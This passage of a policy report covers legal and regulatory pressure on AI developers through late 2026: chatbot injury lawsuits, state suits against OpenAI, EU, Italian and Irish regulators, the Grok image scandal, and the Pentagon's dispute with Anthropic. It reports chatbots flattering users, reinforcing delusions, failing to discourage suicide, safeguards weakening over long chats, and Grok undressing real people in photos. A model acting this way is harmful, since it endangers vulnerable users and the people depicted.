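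| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government could block a dangerous model | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Remain in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators would need no licence | Would override some; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

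Anthropic's draft would have given the company the most protection in June. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a narrow bypass threatened an imminent catastrophe, which would have been difficult on the evidence now public. Safety advocates thought the draft too weak, and its high standard could also delay action against a dangerous model.

The MONITOR Act would move the argument to before the launch, when a delay disrupts fewer customers. The problem could still arise if someone discovered a bypass after the government had approved a model. The SAFE AI Act would change a developer's daily work the most, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028.

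None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. WilmerHale expects more congressional scrutiny of AI companies after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but Trump could veto new legislation. Unless a new statute also limited the Commerce Department's export powers, a developer could pass every new federal test and still receive a letter like Anthropic's.

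## Changing consumer products after injury lawsuits

Unlike the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models, injury lawsuits usually come long after a launch, when millions of people already use the product and some say it harmed them. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a jury deciding an injury case against a chatbot developer or a court ordering one to redesign its chatbot. Developers have changed their products considerably anyway, mostly for teenagers. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, went furthest by ending open-ended chats for everyone under 18.

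### What the plaintiffs claim

Most of the private suits concern suicides, delusions or violent attacks that followed conversations with a chatbot. The main claim is usually defective design, a form of strict liability, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that the company was careless. California's supreme court set out two tests for defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

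The features that plaintiffs call defective are often ones that users like. The families' petition in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists ChatGPT's lasting memory of personal details, its humanlike mannerisms, its constant availability and its sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree with users.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company told users and parents about known dangers. A negligence claim requires proof that the company did not take reasonable care. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the police. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), later complaints allege that public relations executives overruled safety staff who wanted to report the account,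 and OpenAI disputes this. Another complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes negligent entrustment, a claim more familiar from cases against people who lend a car to a dangerous driver.

The states mainly allege deceptive marketing, which they can prove without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### How the defences have fared

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and strict liability applies only to products. Whether ChatGPT is a product is a central question in the coordinated California cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). California bars plaintiffs from using later safety fixes to prove fault, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not cover strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the families may be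 able to use OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that the company could have built a safer version earlier.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected it. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the same argument has come up again in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

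Platform immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. NBC News reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was relying on Section 230 in the *Raine* case. The law fits chatbots poorly because they write their own answers. Character.AI did not invoke it when asking Judge Conway to dismiss the case against the company, so her ruling does not settle whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies.

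Causation may be the companies' best defence. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death, and many people who die by suicide have several risk factors. But judges usually leave disputed facts to a jury, so this defence seldom ends a case early.

When a user attacks someone, the company can also argue that it had no duty to the victim. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would have a harder time arguing this about the Tumbler Ridge attack if it had already flagged the attacker's account.

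### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them.

Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed claims against Google as a supplier of the underlying technology. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), this suggests that product claims can reach companies other than the one whose brand users see. But these rulings decided only whether the case could continue. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) explains that the parties settled before the court finally decided whether the app was a product.

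A court filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). Character.AI had made its largest product change, ending open-ended chats for minors, six weeks before the settlement, so any safety terms in the agreement came later.

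### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In October the Raines amended it to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened ChatGPT's safeguards for conversations about self-harm. Proof of deliberate misconduct could support punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

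OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had serious risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission. The Raines can reply that OpenAI did little at the time to check whether users were minors.

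On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate the Raines' case with 11 others. OpenAI supported the petition, and the Raines, the first family to sue, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a permanent judge took over. By 1 December the proceeding, No. 5431, had grown to 33 suits and was before Judge Ethan Schulman. A father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026 filed one of them.

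Coordination has not put all the cases in one court. First County Bank, which also opposed the petition, is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court over his death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case for the state proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI therefore has to defend cases in two courts over closely related events.

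Judges can act faster when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT, saying he would use it to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order affected one user, whose account OpenAI had suspended the day before she sued.

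### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The commission asked how the companies test for harm to children, enforce age limits, make money from engagement and use personal data. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years; the FTC began a similar one on social media in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It is not known to have published a report from the chatbot inquiry.

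Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT is unsafe.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. The states' main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI promised parents a safe product while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, a claim Montana brings under its privacy law. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

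Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI for civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works and strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They sued two months after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for teenagers. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America. California's attorney general, who sued in November, is a Democrat.

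OpenAI replied that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures describe typical users, so they are weak evidence about the small number of teenagers who may depend on ChatGPT.

### What the companies changed

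| Date | Change | Company's reason | Evidence that legal pressure caused it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers | Safety of younger users | Inferred response, two months after Garcia sued | Google's chatbot already had extra safeguards for teenagers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model | The update was too flattering | None; the Raines had not yet sued | No direct equivalent known |
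| August to October 2025 | OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles users in crisis | Recent cases of people in crisis | Inferred response | Anthropic described similar crisis detection in December 2025 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI added parental controls | Helping families set limits | Inferred response | Google let parents manage children's access to Gemini from spring 2025 |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors | News reports and regulators' questions | Stated response | Anthropic had always required Claude's users to be adults |
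| January 2026 | OpenAI began predicting users' ages | Protecting teenagers while treating adults as adults | Inferred response | Anthropic was developing a way to detect minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Only 0.1% of users chose it each day | Weak inference | Developers routinely retire old models |
| March 2026 | OpenAI again delayed sexual content for adults | Other work had priority | Weak inference | xAI already offered a flirtatious companion |
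| August 2026 | OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens | Stronger protections for teenagers | Inferred response | Character.AI had made a teenage version in 2024, after Garcia sued |

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the best evidence that pressure caused a major change. The company announced it on 29 October 2025, citing news reports and questions from regulators. It first limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended it entirely by 25 November. Its chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban cost the company less than a similar one might cost the maker of a general-purpose chatbot. Character.AI did not name the lawsuits as a reason, but Garcia's case was then heading for trial.

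On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it was working on parental controls. It introduced them five weeks later. In between, the FTC sent its orders and Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate committee. The combined pressure probably sped up the controls, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the *Raine* suit contributed. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation", but a defendant has good reason to describe its safety work that way.

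California law may also have caused later changes. Since January 2026 the state has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. OpenAI introduced break reminders in early August 2025, before the *Raine* suit and before California passed the law.

Lawsuits explain less about the withdrawal of flattering models. Many plaintiffs blame GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that one early user of ChatGPT had no problems with it until GPT-4o arrived. But OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost three weeks before the *Raine* suit. It restored the model for paying customers within days because many of them complained. On the day of the suit, OpenAI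 credited GPT-5 with progress against flattery and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025), but it had done that work too early to be responding to the Raines.

The lawsuits' effect on adult features is harder to judge. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December. OpenAI postponed the feature twice, first while it worked on age prediction, and the *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Suits over emotional dependence gave OpenAI an obvious legal reason to avoid such a product, but it did not cite that reason.

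OpenAI also changed its rules for reporting dangerous users. In February 2026, after Canadian ministers demanded an explanation of its conduct before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it told them that it had made referrals to police easier and would have reported the shooter's account under the new rules. The change looks like a response to the shooting and the ministers' demands. It cannot be a response to the families' US lawsuits, which began in April.

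### Do the changes work?

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it tested an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of the answers met its standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its about 800 million weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate may not hold for these users' conversations.

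Outside tests from the same period were less encouraging. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. The center's tests came before the October update and used different standards, so they do not directly contradict OpenAI's figures. In November, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and researchers at Stanford found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often handled direct statements about suicide well but missed warning signs in longer conversations. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

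Parental controls can also be easy to bypass. In October 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around OpenAI's in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The alert he received about a simulated crisis took roughly a day to arrive. The controls may still help families whose children accept them, but they are least able to protect teenagers who want to hide a conversation.

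Age prediction could help because it does not depend on a teenager's cooperation. OpenAI's system uses the age a person gives, the age of the account and patterns such as the time of day when the person is active. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI did not publish a rate for adults mistaken for minors when it launched the system. If ChatGPT had 600 million adult users, a 1% error rate would wrongly restrict six million of them.

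None of these tests measures whether fewer people come to harm. To find out, researchers would have to compare what happened to similar users with and without the safeguards, using sensitive data that the companies hold.

### Restricting everyone, checking age or improving the model

A developer can apply the same strict limits to every user. It then does not need to know anyone's age, and the limits protect vulnerable adults as well as children. However, they also restrict adults with good reasons to discuss painful subjects, such as novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives. Ending every conversation about suicide may also cut off a suicidal person who has told nobody else.

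Checking users' ages lets a developer apply stricter rules to minors without imposing them on all adults, but it requires more personal data. OpenAI lets adults it has wrongly flagged as minors prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through an outside company, Persona. Such records are attractive to thieves. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from an outside supplier. Users had submitted many of these photos to appeal decisions about their age. A developer can reduce this risk by predicting age first, asking for proof only when someone disputes the result, and deleting the proof quickly.

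Of the three measures, improving the model's behaviour intrudes least on users' privacy and is the only one that can reduce flattery and dependence without excluding anyone. It is also the hardest to verify, since a model can respond well in a short test and badly after weeks of conversation. Some adults dislike the changed behaviour, as the complaints over GPT-4o showed.

Age checks don't protect adults, who were the subject of six of the seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025. One of them was Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died. His parents blame the move to GPT-4o in their suit, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). To prevent such cases, a developer has to improve the model for everyone, and can use age prediction to add limits for minors.

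## Meeting foreign regulators' demands

In April 2023, more than two years before the Raines sued, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to check ChatGPT users' ages. A foreign regulator usually has power only within its own borders, so a developer that receives such a demand has four main choices.

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the product everywhere | X, Elon Musk's social network, stopped its Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing (January 2026) | Users lose the feature even where it was legal |
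| Change it only there | LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, reduced the European data it planned to train on (2025) | Less training data, and separate rules to maintain |
| Delay or withdraw | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks (2023) | Lost users and sales |
| Contest the order | OpenAI challenged a €15 million Italian fine (2024 to 2026) | Legal fees and 15 months of uncertainty |

Companies often combine these responses. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million for breaches unrelated to Grok, such as misleading blue checkmarks. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X still wants an EU court to annul the fine and that the US Justice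 Department has backed its challenge.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' messages and payment information to other people. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in response.

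In April the Garante set its conditions for ChatGPT's return. It required clearer privacy notices, an age gate at sign-up and a public information campaign. OpenAI also had until 30 September to introduce a system that kept out children under 13, and older minors without parental consent.

OpenAI met most of the conditions and restored access on 28 April, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023). The company asked Italian users to confirm their age and let people read, before registering, how it used their data. It also began to rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training, which gives people a right to object, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) explains. The objection form was open to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so Italy's order changed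 the product for users elsewhere in Europe too.

Italy's regulator ordered these changes, and OpenAI made them within a month. OpenAI probably had more to fear from other European regulators copying Italy than from losing Italian sales, which were still very small.

#### The fine and the appeal

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign about how ChatGPT works. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also faulted the company's age checks and its failure to report a data breach. Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024) reports OpenAI's statement that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian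 revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €0.8 million.

A Rome court suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, but the court needed only the first, jurisdiction, to annul the decision, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the regulator where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European establishment when the investigation began but had one in Ireland by February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision.

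PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the law. The court also cancelled the media campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini. The four-week suspension therefore changed ChatGPT more than the fine did.

#### DeepSeek's refusal

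The Garante had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights and run them elsewhere.

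DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. The authority closed a separate investigation in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can invent facts. The clearer warnings required far less work than rebuilding the service to comply with European privacy law would have.

### Grok and sexualised images

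In late December 2025, X users found that Grok's account would undress people in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a rough estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample.

X at first blamed its users, warning that it would punish anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content. On 5 January 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, gave X until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines later that week. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

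X announced its main restrictions on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X also said it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal, which tied that restriction explicitly to local law. The timing strongly suggests that the worldwide limit was also a response to government pressure, but this is an inference. All three Asian countries had restored access to Grok by 1 February.

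Reuters found that, despite the restrictions, Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

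#### The British and European investigations

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. But the Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share content with each other. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom could investigate Grok's activity on X but not the standalone chatbot.

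Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator had made no findings by 14 October. But it had discovered that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. The fix is the best-documented result of the investigation, although it had little to do with Grok.

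The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

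After almost 11 months, neither regulator had penalised X over the images. X introduced its main restrictions within about two weeks of the first reports, so the prospect of blocks and fines influenced the company's decision more than any legal finding did.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the models themselves. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

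A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

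Refusing to sign the code does not exempt a company from the AI Act. Meta, which refused, has to show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the Commission. For signers, the code mostly formalises work they were already doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to say how much of their testing the act caused.

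The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. As of early December, there was no public record of the Commission fining a developer or restricting a model under these powers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

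#### Postponed duties and a new ban

The act's strictest requirements concern "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These requirements affect frontier developers mainly through their business customers. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

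The same amendment banned AI "nudification" from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added the ban after the Grok scandal; it was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

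According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the ban also applies to developers of general image generators, who must have adequate safeguards such as abuse detection. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, when the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their platforms. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban was only days old and could hardly have removed them all, but it will probably be harder to enforce against small anonymous sites than against a company like xAI.

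### Does EU law delay releases?

People often blame the AI Act when a product reaches Europe late. The best-documented delays have other causes:

| Product | Delay in the EU | Law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot (2023) | About two months after its wider release | Privacy | The Irish regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
| Meta's AI assistant (2024–25) | Nine months after Meta paused its plans | Privacy | Agreed change |
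| Meta's Llama models that process images (from 2024) | Withheld | Mainly privacy | Stated response |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024–25) | Five months after the US release | Competition | Stated response |
| OpenAI's Operator (2025) | Three weeks after its wider release | None named | Inferred response |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent (2025) | Six days | None named | Inferred response |

None of these companies named the AI Act as the main reason for a delay. The act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all the launches known to have been delayed. Companies may have prepared for the act before then, and it may have caused unannounced delays since, but the public evidence points mostly to privacy law.

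The delayed EU launch of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser for its user, shows how easily people assume a legal cause. OpenAI extended Operator to many countries in February 2025 but left out the EU until 13 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025). MSPowerUser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe* blamed regulatory hurdles, while OpenAI said only that it was working on the launch. Neither the AI Act nor privacy law fully explains the pattern, since Switzerland, which is outside the AI Act, also had to wait, while Britain, whose privacy law is very similar to the EU's, did not.

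Competition law can also bring a product to Europe first. Since July 2026, people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have been able to use ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, because the EU made Meta open WhatsApp to rival chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that OpenAI restored access only in that area.

#### What Irish reviews change

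Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) often reviews AI products before they launch in the EU. The review is voluntary, but the DPC can open a formal inquiry if a company ignores its concerns. The DPC reports that it reviewed about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and made recommendations in most cases (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

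OpenAI told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) about ChatGPT agent in February 2025, five months before launch. According to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the regulator asked for a demonstration and recommended clearer warnings, which OpenAI added. The early contact may explain why the product reached Europeans only six days after it launched elsewhere. Meta, by contrast, had to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, just before training was due to begin. It resumed the plan the following year with longer notice to users, an easier objection form and better filtering of personal data.

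Reviews can also limit the data used to train a model. LinkedIn agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period and to do more to exclude users under 18. In November 2026, X stopped training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

A larger concession followed on 4 December. Several companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could read, but they promised not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). The commission did not name the companies. These agreed changes affect training data more directly than most of the copyright suits have so far.

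### Are the demands worth the cost?

Regulators argue that intervening early prevents harm that a later fine cannot repair. For example, somebody who emails a friend may not know that the friend has connected an AI agent to the inbox, so a right to opt out is of little use to them. Once a developer has trained a model on the email, removing its influence is difficult. Similarly, the people whose photographs Grok altered did not need to use Grok to be harmed by it.

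The companies reply that delay does harm too. In a policy paper for Europe, OpenAI (2026) argued that AI is one of the few ways to raise the continent's weak productivity, and cited a European Investment Bank finding that AI already increases labour productivity by around 4%. That figure measures the benefit of using AI, not the harm from getting a particular product late. A six-day wait does Europeans almost no harm, but nine months without a useful tool could matter.

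The companies have a better argument about uncertainty. Meta and LinkedIn changed their plans after months of talks, but the DPC has not approved either company's training or found it lawful, so both could still face an inquiry. OpenAI spent 15 months fighting a fine from a regulator that turned out to lack jurisdiction. A developer that cooperates early can reasonably ask for a clear answer in return.

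Vergnolle, who wants stronger enforcement, doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have not vigorously enforced existing ones. The Grok case supports this view, because X already had a legal duty to assess risks to children when Grok began undressing them in images. The new ban would have added little without enforcement.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers may soon need their own government's permission for some foreign business. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It is narrower in this respect than the US directive to Anthropic.

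A developer would have to check whether its model is on the list. If so, it would need a licence to install the model in a foreign data centre, but could keep serving foreign customers from China. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

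The draft could make it harder for a company like DeepSeek to satisfy European privacy regulators, who object to Chinese companies sending Europeans' data to China. The company could run its model in Europe instead, but it would need a Chinese licence if the model is restricted. Serving Europeans from China would not require a licence, but it would leave the privacy problem unsolved.

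## Setting limits on military use of a model

The US military asked Anthropic for fewer restrictions on its models, whereas foreign regulators mostly want developers to restrict what their models do. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. When Anthropic refused to drop these two limits in February 2026, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company.

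### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic's two limits on military use caused no trouble at first. The department vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work while the limits were in place, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the dispute.

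That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, an objection that could disappear as models improve. It objected to mass surveillance because it thought existing law does not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can legally buy location records from data brokers, and a model could turn them into profiles of millions of people.

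In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to the military. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply it without limits.

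Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The formal notice reached the company later that day.

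### Two statutes and two courts

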